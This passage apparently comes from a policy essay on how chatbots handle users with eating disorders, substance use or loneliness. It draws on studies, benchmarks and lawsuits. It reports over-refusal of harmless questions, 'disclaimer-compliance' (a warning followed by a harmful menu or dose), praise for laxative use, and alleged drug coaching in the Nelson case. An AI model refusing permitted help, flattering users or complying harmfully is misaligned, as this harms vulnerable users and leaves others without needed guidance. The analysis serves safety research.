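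Other estimates are lower. *A meta-analysis of mortality rates in eating disorders* (2025) put the overall ratio at 3.4, with 5.2 for anorexia and 2.2 for bulimia. *Mortality and hospital admissions in people with eating disorders*, which used English health records and adjusted for other differences between patients, found a ratio of 2.15 overall and no clear increase for bulimia. All three found anorexia to be the most dangerous, so even a threshold set only for eating disorders covers illnesses with quite different death rates.

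The Royal College of Psychiatrists attributes 20% of deaths among adults with anorexia to suicide, so a chatbot also has reason to ask about suicidal thoughts when a user shows signs of an eating disorder.

### Red, amber and green

The College's guidance is for doctors and nurses who have to decide whether a patient's life is in immediate danger. They rate each sign on a long list as red, amber or green, for high, intermediate or low danger. One red or two amber ratings should probably put the patient in the high-risk group.

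These ratings mostly describe the present state of the body, so they are less open to the objection that risk levels for suicidal patients fail to predict what a patient will do. However, the College based many of its recommendations on expert consensus because there was little research, and it lists validating the framework as future work. It wants the ratings to inform clinical judgement, not replace it.

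A chatbot can't check most of the signs, including pulse, blood pressure, temperature, muscle strength, heart rhythm and blood chemistry. Some patients would have to be weighed repeatedly to find out how fast they are losing weight. The College warns that even a family doctor may need to see a patient in person to complete the assessment.

A chatbot could ask a user about refusing food, vomiting, exercise, self-harm and willingness to accept treatment. But the College also lists reasons to distrust reassuring signs. Patients can look well and remain very energetic until they collapse. Blood tests can be normal in advanced malnutrition. Fear of gaining weight can keep patients from answering accurately, so clinicians also ask parents or carers. People with bulimia can be at risk of dying even at a normal weight.

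The College tells staff not to reassure patients that their risk is low, because this can strengthen their belief that nothing needs to change. It also advises against discussing risk levels and body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height) with them. A chatbot that gave users a colour rating might therefore harm them even if the rating were correct. Even a child with green ratings gets a routine referral to mental health services under BNSSG ICB's *An all-age risk assessment framework based on Managing Emergencies in Eating Disorders*, written for doctors in the Bristol area.

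### Food noise

Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise & False Safety*, tested whether language models change their answers when a user mentions an eating disorder. Each of their 11,712 prompts paired a context with a request. A neutral context might be "I want to eat well", while a risky one disclosed an eating disorder, claimed medical authority or mentioned an ill friend. A neutral request might ask what to eat today, while a risky one asked for a severely restricted meal plan or for permission to eat something that isn't food.

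Three small open models from 2024 received the prompts without a system prompt or earlier conversation. This table shows how often each model refused outright.

| Context | Request | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Neutral | Risky | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| Risky | Neutral | 46% | 94% | 46% |
| Risky | Risky | 70% | 83% | 97% |

Mentioning an illness affected the models' responses much more than the danger of the request did. Gemma refused to answer nearly everyone who disclosed an eating disorder and asked an ordinary question, such as whether they could eat their mother's cake, but it almost never refused a risky request from someone who disclosed nothing.

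A clinician who specialises in eating disorders and co-wrote the paper then rated 268 of the answers. The next table shows the share the clinician considered unsafe. Each percentage is based on only 21 to 23 answers.

| Context | Request | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 4.3% | 30.4% | 30.4% |
| Neutral | Risky | 71.4% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Risky | Neutral | 91.3% | 0% | 43.5% |
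| Risky | Risky | 68.2% | 0% | 39.1% |

Pucci and colleagues summarise these results by saying that up to about 30% of responses to neutral requests were unsafe, rising to 68.2% in risky contexts. The 68.2% is for one model, Qwen, when both parts of the prompt were risky, and it probably overestimates the rate for the full set of prompts. Qwen answered every prompt in the clinician's sample, but in the full set it refused 70% of prompts in which both parts were risky. If those refusals were safe and the remaining answers were as bad as the sampled ones, about 21% of responses would be unsafe. The same calculation gives about 49% for ordinary requests in a risky context.

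The second row may matter most in practice, because it resembles a situation where someone hides an eating disorder and asks for a harsh diet. Each of the three models gave 15 unsafe answers out of 21 in that row.

For the 30% figure on neutral requests, the clinician counted an answer as unsafe if it could plausibly sustain disordered eating, so the figure is evidence about H, the threshold formula's term for harm to someone at risk. It doesn't show how many of the people who ask such questions are at risk, and the same answers might do everyone else no harm.

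The clinician often objected to the wording. Food noise means persistent, unwanted and distressing thoughts about food. Pucci and colleagues also use the term for language that may contribute to such thoughts, including calorie counts, praise for "clean" foods, rules about portions and tricks for feeling full. One user who asked only for a day's meals to "eat right" got the calories and protein in each item. About 9% of the words in the models' replies matched the researchers' lists of food-noise terms when both parts of the prompt were neutral, compared with between 0.5% and 3% when both were risky.

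These counts are a rough measure. The lists contain words such as "broccoli", "baked" and "fresh", so a harmless recipe would score highly. The researchers also took much of the vocabulary from the same models' replies.

The models' caution varied with details that should have made little difference. Llama refused 73% of prompts that mentioned anorexia and 82% of those that used the full name, anorexia nervosa, but only 41% of those that mentioned binge eating disorder. It also refused men more often than women, and women more often than nonbinary people. When users claimed medical authority, Qwen became much more compliant and the other two models became stricter.

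### Unsafe refusals and safe answers

The clinician rated all 60 outright refusals as safe. The other 208 replies gave some kind of answer, and the clinician rated 44.7% of those as safe. The safe answers tended to offer broad, balanced information without restrictive rules.

The refusals that went wrong were partial ones. In one exchange, a user with anorexia asked for a day's meals. The model expressed sympathy, urged them to see a specialist, and then supplied a full menu with portions. Pucci and colleagues call this disclaimer-compliance. It can be worse than it looks, because the warning makes the advice seem more careful than it is. A test that searched for warnings or referrals might count such a reply as a success. (It was rare in this study, at 0.24% of all replies.)

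Someone who asks a chatbot "Am I allowed to eat butter?" may be checking a food rule. A simple yes, even if kindly meant, can leave them needing permission for the next meal, much as reassurance leads people with obsessive-compulsive disorder to seek more of it. A better reply might address the worry behind the question.

These ratings count an outright refusal as safe because it contains no harmful advice, but they don't cover what the person does next. Clinicians the researchers consulted doubted that sending people to a leaflet would be enough, especially for isolated users looking for approval. They suggested short pauses and reflective questions, such as whether the person is sure they want to know. The chatbot would then refuse to assist but continue the conversation, which requires it to distinguish someone who stayed at home because they were sad from someone who stayed at home to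 punish themselves for eating.

Some psychiatrists would keep these patients away from chatbots. *Chatbots Are Dangerous for Eating Disorders* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) argues that chatbots make these illnesses worse by readily agreeing with users. Its co-author Allen Frances led the task force for an earlier edition of the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis. The article cites a ten-day study in which 26 patients used a chatbot built for eating disorders and none questioned its mistakes. It advises patients to avoid AI companions and therapists until safe, specialised ones exist. This advice can protect only people who know they are ill. The trials of Tessa and similar scripted programmes also suggest that a carefully limited chatbot can help.

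### Newer models

Larger and more recent models contain a great deal of information about eating disorders. *Benchmarking Generative Artificial Intelligence Against Human Judgment in Eating Disorder Case Recognition* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.4 on a written description of a person who was restricting food, and varied the person's weight. The model identified an actual or possible eating disorder in every trial when the weight was low or average, and in 90% of trials when it was higher. In earlier research, the rates for clinicians were 47% for low weight, 21% for average weight and 16% for higher weight.

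But the researchers had asked ChatGPT what the problem was. Users with an eating disorder generally ask for something else, so the chatbot has to notice the problem unprompted. Wang and colleagues tested this by putting 97 questions from an online eating disorder forum to three current open models, GLM-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. They sent each question alone and then with 16 short user profiles. The profiles varied in race, gender and BMI, and some also revealed an eating disorder.

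Claude graded each answer for seven kinds of harm, such as encouraging disordered behaviour or helping to hide symptoms. For each, an answer earned two points for low risk, one for medium and none for high, and its safety score was the percentage it earned of the 14 possible points. The models almost never refused to answer. With profiles, GLM scored 82.8%, Gemma 79.5% and Qwen 67.7%. High-risk ratings were about twice as common without a profile, even though the questions often contained the forum's jargon. When a profile revealed an eating disorder, scores rose by 10 to 14 points.

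BMI made the largest difference. Gemma and GLM answered the same question about 15 points more safely when the profile gave a low BMI instead of a high one, and Qwen answered 25 points more safely. Some extra caution is reasonable, since mortality rises as BMI falls. But a gap this large leaves heavier people with much less protection, and the College insists that patients should never be denied more intensive care solely because their BMI is normal or high. Women also got slightly safer answers than men, although in the English health records, men with eating disorders died at 4.6 times the rate of other men, compared with 1.85 times for women.

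The true scores may be lower. A clinician who checked a sample of the grades chose the same risk level as Claude 74% of the time, and when they differed, Claude was usually more lenient.

Commercial models have a similar weakness. In May 2026 Mpathic, a company that AI developers pay to improve their models, published tests in which clinicians scored long conversations with six models. GeekWire reported that the models did worst on eating disorders because users presented the signs as dieting, discipline or healthy living. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of harmful behaviour. GPT-5.2 was often supportive but the most likely to give harmful information. In one conversation, a user casually mentioned taking a laxative, and the model praised her for it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. Anthropic's high scores for Claude Fable 5.1 on disordered eating come from single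 messages, not long conversations.

### A stricter default for everyone

If chatbots can't reliably tell who is ill, a company could make them more careful with everyone who asks about food. According to Schnepper, anorexia and bulimia have a lifetime prevalence of 1% to 2%. If 2% of the people asking a question were ill, restricting the answer would be worthwhile only if answering someone who is ill did more than 49 times as much harm as needlessly restricting the answer for someone who isn't. The true share is probably higher for questions about rapid weight loss, since people with eating disorders have more reason to ask them. If it were 10%, the harm would have to be more than nine times as great.

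Few people lose much if a chatbot refuses to write a severely restrictive diet, because anyone who needs one for medical reasons should get it from the clinician supervising them. Requests for such diets are therefore a good case for one strict rule that applies to every user. Only such a rule would have helped in Pucci and colleagues' second row, where nothing in the context suggested that the user was ill.

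Refusing all diet advice would do far more harm. People ask about food because they have diabetes, are training for a race or cook for a family, or because a doctor told them to lose weight. Wang and colleagues argue that refusing such questions indiscriminately would treat ordinary concerns as symptoms and deny people useful guidance. A person who gets no answer may also turn to a less careful diet website.

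A company could instead change how its chatbot talks about food by default. It could leave out calorie counts that nobody requested, stop calling foods "clean" or "guilty", and avoid assuming that everyone wants to be thinner. Most users would lose almost nothing, so even a small benefit to those at risk would justify the change. People who need figures, such as those counting carbohydrates to manage diabetes, could still ask for them. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because Pucci, Wang and their colleagues graded what models wrote and did not measure whether anyone ate differently after reading it.

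With these defaults in place, a chatbot could save its stronger restrictions for people who show signs of illness, as Anthropic's rule on diet and exercise figures does. Some people's questions will look worrying only when read together, as the meals get smaller and the exercise increases.

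## Substance use

Some of the people who ask a chatbot about drugs will take them whatever it replies.

### Harm reduction

Health services that accept this practice harm reduction, which aims to make drug use less dangerous without requiring people to stop. Its best-supported tool is naloxone, a medicine that restores breathing after an opioid overdose. Bystanders can give it as a nasal spray, and *Impact of Bystander Naloxone on Emergency Medical Transport Refusal After Opioid Overdose* describes this as generally safe and effective at preventing immediate deaths. An analysis of more than 1.1 million US health records, cited in *Attitudes Among Physician Associates Regarding Naloxone Prescribing*, linked prescribing naloxone alongside opioids to fewer overdoses, although this is only a correlation.

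Naloxone can save someone only if another person is there to recognise the overdose. *Digital transformation of the harm reduction sector* notes that people at risk often use drugs alone, which makes an overdose more likely to kill them. According to *The Opioid Safety Toolkit*, people who take prescribed opioids often know little about the dangers, and some don't realise that their medicine is an opioid. A chatbot can describe the signs of an overdose, explain where to get naloxone and urge people not to use alone. It can also tell them to call an ambulance even if naloxone works, because it can wear off before the opioid does.

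Warnings about combining drugs matter because many overdoses involve more than one. *Psychoactive prescription drug use and misuse in patients on opioid agonist treatment* explains that taking other opioids with methadone, a treatment for opioid addiction, increases the risk that breathing will slow dangerously. Benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives that includes Xanax, also raise the risk of overdose for these patients. Only a quarter of the patients in the study had access to naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses.

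Drug checking means testing a sample to find out what it contains, for example with a paper strip that detects fentanyl, a very strong opioid that can contaminate other drugs. The evidence for it is weaker than for naloxone. Studies mostly show that people change their plans after an unexpected result, and there is less evidence on how drug checking affects deaths.

If a chatbot refuses to discuss any of this, a person who has already decided to take a drug may take it without the warning or seek worse advice elsewhere. In the threshold formula's terms, H is negative, so no probability of risk can justify the refusal. This is an inference from services run by people. Researchers don't yet know where users turn after a chatbot refuses them, or whether more of them overdose.

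The argument also applies to only some requests. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) calls a blanket refusal to discuss drug interactions an "abdication", but distinguishes explaining how to test a drug for fentanyl from explaining how to make methamphetamine. Withholding instructions for making methamphetamine does not endanger someone who uses drugs. Questions about how much to take are harder to classify. Harm reduction services discuss amounts, but a wrong figure can kill, so the case for answering depends on how often the chatbot is right.

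### How clinicians grade substance use

Clinicians often start with a few screening questions. The AUDIT-C, which Kristen Bush and colleagues published in 1998, asks how often a person drinks, how much they drink on a typical day, and how often they have six or more drinks on one occasion. Each answer scores from 0 to 4, and a high total means the clinician should find out more.

To decide what treatment someone needs, many American clinicians use the criteria of the American Society of Addiction Medicine (ASAM). The fourth edition has six dimensions:

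- intoxication, withdrawal and addiction medications
- physical health
- psychiatric and cognitive conditions
- risks arising from the person's substance use
- the environment in which they would recover
- their preferences, and the obstacles to treatment

The first five point to a level of care, from outpatient appointments to a hospital bed, and the sixth helps the clinician and patient agree on a plan. Two people who drink the same amount can therefore need very different care. One may have had seizures during an earlier withdrawal and live alone, while the other is healthy and has a partner who can help.

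The criteria match care to present needs, so they largely avoid the objection that clinicians can't predict who will die. A chatbot can't examine anyone, but it could ask about several of the dimensions and use the answers to judge how urgently a person should see a clinician. The answers are much less useful for deciding whether to answer a question about safety, because a dangerous drug combination can kill a first-time user as well as someone who is dependent.

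### When stopping is dangerous

A chatbot that won't discuss drug use may just advise people to stop. For someone physically dependent on alcohol or benzodiazepines, stopping suddenly can cause seizures and sometimes death. Heavy drinkers who stop can also develop delirium tremens, a medical emergency that involves severe confusion. Opioid withdrawal is less often fatal in itself, but it lowers tolerance, so returning to the usual amount afterwards can cause an overdose.

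A chatbot should therefore ask someone who wants to quit whether they drink or take sedatives every day and whether they have had withdrawal symptoms before. If so, it should tell them not to stop abruptly and to get medical supervision. Writing them a schedule for cutting down is risky too. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reported that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a plan for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that kept her alive. Her medicine was a prescribed treatment, but a wrong schedule poses a similar danger to someone dependent on sedatives.

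### How accurately chatbots answer

*HRIPBench* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models on 2,160 questions like those people who use drugs ask. Of these, 1,638 were yes-or-no questions about safety, such as whether someone can drive after taking a particular drug. Another 372 asked for a number, and 150 asked about the risk of combining two substances. The reference answers came from four harm reduction sources, so "correct" means consistent with those sources.

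The models seldom refused. Ten of the 11 gave a usable answer to at least 95% of the questions, though their instructions described the task and specified the form of the answer. Accuracy was a bigger problem, with no model exceeding 90% on the yes-or-no questions. The worst, a medical model called OpenBio-70B, scored 59% because it answered "no" to almost everything.

Most of the errors were on the cautious side. GPT-4.1's scores imply that it answered "no" to 22% of the questions whose answer in the sources was "yes", but "yes" to only about 3% of those whose answer was "no". When the researchers gave it relevant passages from the sources, the rate of wrong "no" answers fell to about 12%, while the rate of wrong "yes" answers stayed the same.

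Numerical answers were much worse, with accuracy often below 60% even when Wang and colleagues allowed a margin of error. Some mistakes were minor, such as misjudging how long withdrawal symptoms last, but others could have led someone to take too much.

The models tended to overstate the risk of combining substances, but they sometimes severely understated it. OpenAI's o4-mini described mixing opioids with ketamine as low-risk under medical supervision, which few people asking would have. The source material rated the combination "Dangerous" because someone who passes out may choke on their own vomit. Giving the models this material eliminated such severe underestimates but made milder ones more common.

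These results support different rules for different questions about drugs. The models were fairly reliable at recognising danger and unreliable with figures, so a company has good reason to let a chatbot give warnings but not amounts. Anthropic's instructions on illegal drugs make roughly this distinction.

The models in HRIPBench are now old, and more recent evidence is less detailed. *Artificial intelligence tools answer addiction questions accurately but lack medical nuance* (Petrova, May 2026) describes a study in which chatbots' answers about addiction broadly matched US national guidelines but often lacked the detail an individual would need. In an earlier study, clinicians rated two models' answers about substance use highly overall, according to the Recovery Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence*. Both findings are consistent with HRIPBench, since an accurate general answer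 can still omit the fact that matters to the person asking.

Specialised tools try to solve this by limiting the chatbot's sources. TalkingDrugs' *Is there a place for AI in harm reduction?* describes Drugbot, which uses one model to sort each question into a category, such as dosage or method of use, and then answers from a chosen set of sources. Some of these are crowdsourced, so the answers still depend on how carefully the developers choose their sources.

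Some safety tests would penalise practical harm reduction. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) includes a drug-related item that allows a neutral explanation of harm reduction as a public health idea, but not its application to prohibited recreational drugs. Anthropic's conservative grading similarly marked some risk-reducing advice as harmful. Training a model to do well on such tests might make it less useful to people who will take a drug anyway.

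### Adolescents and patients in simulated conversations

In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested how 25 popular chatbots respond to teenagers in trouble. One researcher played an adolescent in three scripted situations, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

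| Rating | General assistants (10) | Companion chatbots (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically appropriate | 83.3% | 22.2% |
| Recognised the need for further care | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 73.3% | 11.1% |

Companion chatbots, which users talk to as friends or fictional characters, did far worse. Brewster and colleagues report that ratings were comparable across the three situations but give no separate figures for substance use. With only 25 conversations per situation, the study could have missed a moderate difference between them. It suggests that the choice of product mattered a great deal, so a careful policy on drugs at one company does little to protect teenagers who use another company's companion.

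*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) examined longer conversations about alcohol. The researchers created 15 simulated patients with alcohol use disorder, who differed in their type of problem and readiness to change, and scheduled each for four weekly sessions. They gave ChatGPT and Gemini a prompt for motivational interviewing, the counselling style that PsychoSafe also draws on. They also tested a popular "Psychologist" character on Character.AI, a US government booklet about drinking, and ChatGPT with a minimal prompt. They included a deliberately cruel chatbot as a sixth condition to check that the method could detect bad care, and every patient dropped out after one session with it.

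Between sessions, a language model decided what had happened to the patient that week. In total, the researchers simulated 369 sessions.

| Condition | Harmful events, such as relapse | Suicides | Severe psychological breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, minimal prompt | 217 | 3 | 7 |
| Gemini, counselling prompt | 262 | 1 | 2 |
| Character.AI | 268 | 4 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, counselling prompt | 362 | 1 | 12 |
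| Booklet | 489 | 4 | 4 |

The counselling prompt included instructions for handling a crisis, and ChatGPT did assess danger more often with it. Yet its simulated patients had significantly more harmful events than those who talked to ChatGPT without it. Gemini did significantly better than ChatGPT with the same prompt. A company can't assume that instructions written for one domain will work, or that they will work equally well after it changes the model. (The differences in suicides were too small to be statistically significant.)

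The patients in this study were simulated, so the booklet's poor result doesn't show that handing someone a leaflet is worse than talking to them. Nine participants, most of them health professionals, rated the realism of the simulated patients and their outcomes at 3.77 out of 5 on average. The simulation is therefore a reasonable way to find faults in chatbots, but weak evidence about how real drinkers would fare.

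### The case for refusing

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old Californian student, died on 31 May 2025 after taking alcohol, Xanax and kratom, a plant-based drug with opioid-like effects. His parents sued OpenAI a year later. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT at first refused to discuss drugs with him, but that an updated model began coaching him in 2024. They allege that it suggested drugs to suit the experience he wanted, offered to make playlists and, on the day he died, recommended combining kratom and Xanax. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said the version he used was no longer available.

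Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, a press release from the family's lawyers, also alleges that ChatGPT failed to recognise signs that Nelson was dying and did not tell him to seek medical help. ChatGPT reportedly called the combination dangerous but then suggested an amount anyway. Pucci and colleagues found a similar pattern in answers about eating disorders, where chatbots gave a disclaimer and then complied.

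Opponents of harm reduction by chatbot can argue that the early refusals were safer than what followed, and that advice on using a drug more safely easily becomes advice on using it, particularly over months of friendly conversation. A system that always refuses doesn't have to keep telling the two apart. Harm reduction workers have similar concerns. In Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?*, Lana Durjava of the International Network of People Who Use Drugs warns that AI's conclusions can be too general for a person's situation. The article adds that a compassionate, credible tone can lead users to trust answers that contain critical errors.

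This is a strong argument against suggesting doses, recommending drugs and encouraging drug use. It is a weaker argument against giving warnings, since an accurate answer to Nelson's last questions would have been to take nothing more and get help.

How accurate a chatbot's answers about a dangerous drug combination need to be depends on how many of the people asking would take it anyway. Suppose 100 people ask, and 50 of them would take it if the chatbot refused to answer. A correct warning would stop 20 of those 50, but a falsely reassuring answer would persuade 30 of the other 50 to take it. Answering then prevents more use than it causes as long as fewer than 40% of the answers are falsely reassuring. If only 10 of the 100 would take it after a refusal, and a warning would stop four of them while false reassurance would still persuade 30 others, the limit falls to about 12%.

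The second group may resemble younger teenagers, more of whom are probably curious about drugs than committed to using them. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* lists dangerous substances among the subjects that need extra care with under-18s. That is a good reason to give teenagers less detail and involve a trusted adult sooner, but it doesn't justify withholding the signs of an overdose from a 15-year-old whose friend won't wake up.

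Companies also have legal reasons to refuse. The Nelson complaint claims that giving dosing advice amounted to practising medicine without a licence. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* describes another suit with the same accusation. A company can be sued over advice that someone followed, but a person who was refused advice would find it harder to prove that the refusal caused their overdose. Staying silent may not always protect a company from liability, however. In 2002 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy had a duty to warn a customer or her doctor when it knew she was allergic to a prescribed drug. Courts have not yet settled whether to treat chatbots like pharmacists.

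### One question under three policies

Suppose an adult asks whether it is dangerous to take an opioid painkiller with a benzodiazepine.

Under uniform refusal, the chatbot would decline to answer and perhaps offer a helpline. That protects the company from giving a wrong answer, but the person doesn't learn that the two drugs together can stop their breathing. Uniform protection would allow an answer, provided the company had tested its safeguards for drugs as thoroughly as those for suicide.

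Under a domain-calibrated policy, the chatbot would confirm that combining an opioid with a benzodiazepine is dangerous, without first estimating how likely the person is to misuse drugs. It would explain that alcohol adds to the danger and that naloxone reverses the effects of the opioid but not the benzodiazepine. It would also describe the signs of an overdose and say when to call an ambulance. Since the person may already be taking both drugs on prescription, it would advise them to speak to their doctor or pharmacist and not to stop either one suddenly.

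A person-calibrated policy would give the same warning and adapt the rest of the answer to the person. If they had already taken both drugs and felt very drowsy, the chatbot would tell them to call an ambulance before explaining anything. If they sounded hopeless, it would ask about suicide, because they might be looking for a dangerous combination. In that case, confirming the danger could do harm, so the chatbot should keep its answer general and focus on the person's safety.

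The person might then ask how much of each would be safe. A chatbot following the domain-calibrated policy would refuse to give a figure, explain that it cannot identify a safe amount for them, and continue the conversation. One following the person-calibrated policy might give a figure to someone who claimed to be an experienced user or a nurse. But it can't verify either claim, and the errors in HRIPBench suggest that its figure could be wrong even if the claim were true.

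## Loneliness and emotional reliance

Someone who tells a chatbot about spending the weekend alone usually wants company, so there is no dangerous information to withhold. The danger for them is emotional reliance, which builds up gradually, whereas a wrong answer about a drug combination can contribute to a death the same night.

### Harm that builds up

A system that judges one message at a time will miss this kind of harm. For example, someone might talk to a chatbot on 300 evenings and lose touch with a close friend as a result. Each conversation accounts for about a 300th of the loss, so restricting any one of them would prevent almost none of it. H in the threshold formula is therefore close to zero each time, and the system would allow all 300 conversations.

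The company therefore needs a threshold for how the chatbot relates to the person, not for what it tells them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes "relationship-seeking" behaviour, which includes simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal investment in the user. Past the threshold, a chatbot would do less of this and talk more about the people in the user's life.

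Refusing to discuss loneliness would be a poor way for chatbots to limit emotional reliance. Loneliness affects one person in six worldwide, according to WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025), and it isn't a diagnosis. *Longitudinal associations between loneliness and outcomes of Common Mental Disorders (CMDs)* (Stefanidou, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as distress at the gap between the relationships a person has and the ones they want, which someone with plenty of friends can feel. A refusal would turn lonely people away, which may distress them, and do nothing about reliance that grows out of conversations on other subjects.

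### No agreed levels of risk

Researchers often measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale. The full version has 20 questions about how often a person has feelings such as being left out. Each answer scores from 1 to 4, so totals run from 20 to 80.

Nobody has established the score at which loneliness becomes dangerous. A score of 50 is "moderately high" by the bands in *The Role of Functional Deficits, Depression, and Cognitive Symptoms*, a study of older people in Mexico City. It is high by the bands in *Frailty Assessment and Its Impact on Loneliness among Older Adults*, and normal by the cut-off in *Prevalence and predictors of loneliness among university students*. *Using a Loneliness Measure to Screen for Risk of Mental Health Problems* suggests a cut-off of five on a three-question version, but only as a starting point that clinics would need to test. A company that wants to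 grade loneliness has no ratings to adapt like the red, amber and green ones for eating disorders.

Lonely people are more likely to have suicidal thoughts. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Loneliness as an Interface Between Alzheimer's Disease and Suicidal Behaviour*, pooled earlier studies and found that the odds were 2.17 times as high. If 4% of people who aren't lonely had such thoughts, about 8% of lonely people would. The review's figure for deaths by suicide is higher, at 4.9, but appears to come from a single study.

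It is less clear that loneliness causes suicidal thoughts. *Loneliness, Anxiety Symptoms, Depressive Symptoms, and Suicidal Ideation* (Schafer, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 62,685 people, found that loneliness statistically explained part of the link between depression or anxiety and suicidal thoughts, but it measured everything at one time. Stefanidou and colleagues reviewed studies that followed people with depression or anxiety over time, and found only limited and inconsistent evidence that lonelier people later had more suicidal thoughts. A chatbot should therefore stay alert to suicide risk when someone is lonely, but it has little reason to treat loneliness itself as an emergency.

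### Relief after a conversation

Talking to a chatbot can make people feel less lonely for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which companion chatbots reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube and about as much as talking to a stranger, apparently because users felt heard.

In one week-long experiment, 314 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day. Their average loneliness on a 100-point scale was about 37 before a conversation and 31 after it. Loneliness also declined over the week, but about as fast as in a comparison group that only filled in a daily questionnaire. The experiment is good evidence that people feel less lonely right after a conversation, but much weaker evidence that this effect builds over the week.

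A longer comparison was less favourable to chatbots. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) describes a study at the university in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports a drop of around 9%. The chatbot did no better than the journal. The comparison may have favoured the human partners, because the students had met them briefly face to face and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

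A product designed for well-being may do better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of an app called Flourish, reports that students' loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but fell more among those given the app.

### Reliance over weeks

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Average loneliness fell slightly, and so did socialising with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the study can't show that the chatbot caused either change.

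Peart and her colleagues cite this study for the link between heavier use and loneliness. Participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, and those who used it longer each day ended the study lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, after adjustment for their starting levels of both. The associations were small, with regression coefficients of 0.03 for loneliness on a scale of 1 to 4 and 0.10 for emotional dependence on a scale of 1 to 5.

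The researchers assigned the topics, and the results complicate any rule based on subject matter. People given personal topics became slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavier users, impersonal conversation was associated with greater dependence, so a safeguard triggered only by emotional subjects would have missed people whose heavy use was impersonal.

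Kirk and colleagues instead altered the internal activity of an open model to make it more or less relationship-seeking. In their study, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the more distant ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the difference was 4 points. Yet over the month, people who talked to the relationship-seeking versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and became keener to seek AI companionship in future.

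The researchers describe this as "wanting" something more while "liking" it less. They found the pattern in 23% of participants and treat it as a sign of dependency, though a much milder one than addiction. Combining a relationship-seeking model with emotional conversations produced about one extra case for every 11 people. The relationship-seeking versions did not detectably improve emotional or social health.

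Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations increased reliance, but Fang and colleagues did not. Fang's measure of dependence covered distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot, while Kirk's measure of reliance included acting on its advice. In addition, Kirk's comparison group debated politics, which gives people less reason to return to the chatbot with a problem. The effect of emotional topics is therefore uncertain.

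The best evidence on people who already use chatbots comes from an experiment that took the chatbots away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked access to more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group also saw more people in person. Among the 442 participants who answered a survey two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

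The effects are small, but most participants were not using ChatGPT for company. About 84% used it mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants who gave it up said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked the AI. Participants knew which group they were in. All had also agreed to abstain for $40 a week, so the experiment may have left out the people most attached to their chatbots.

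Longer studies are consistent with harm but can't establish it. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, users who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with other people, and users who spent less time with other people had lower well-being. All three were measured at the same time, so unhappy people may have withdrawn first and turned to chatbots afterwards.

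*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year and found some evidence that social chatbot use and loneliness each predict the other. Social use predicted later loneliness when loneliness was measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but not the reverse. Its authors urge caution because the analysis was exploratory.

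### How relief and dependence fit together

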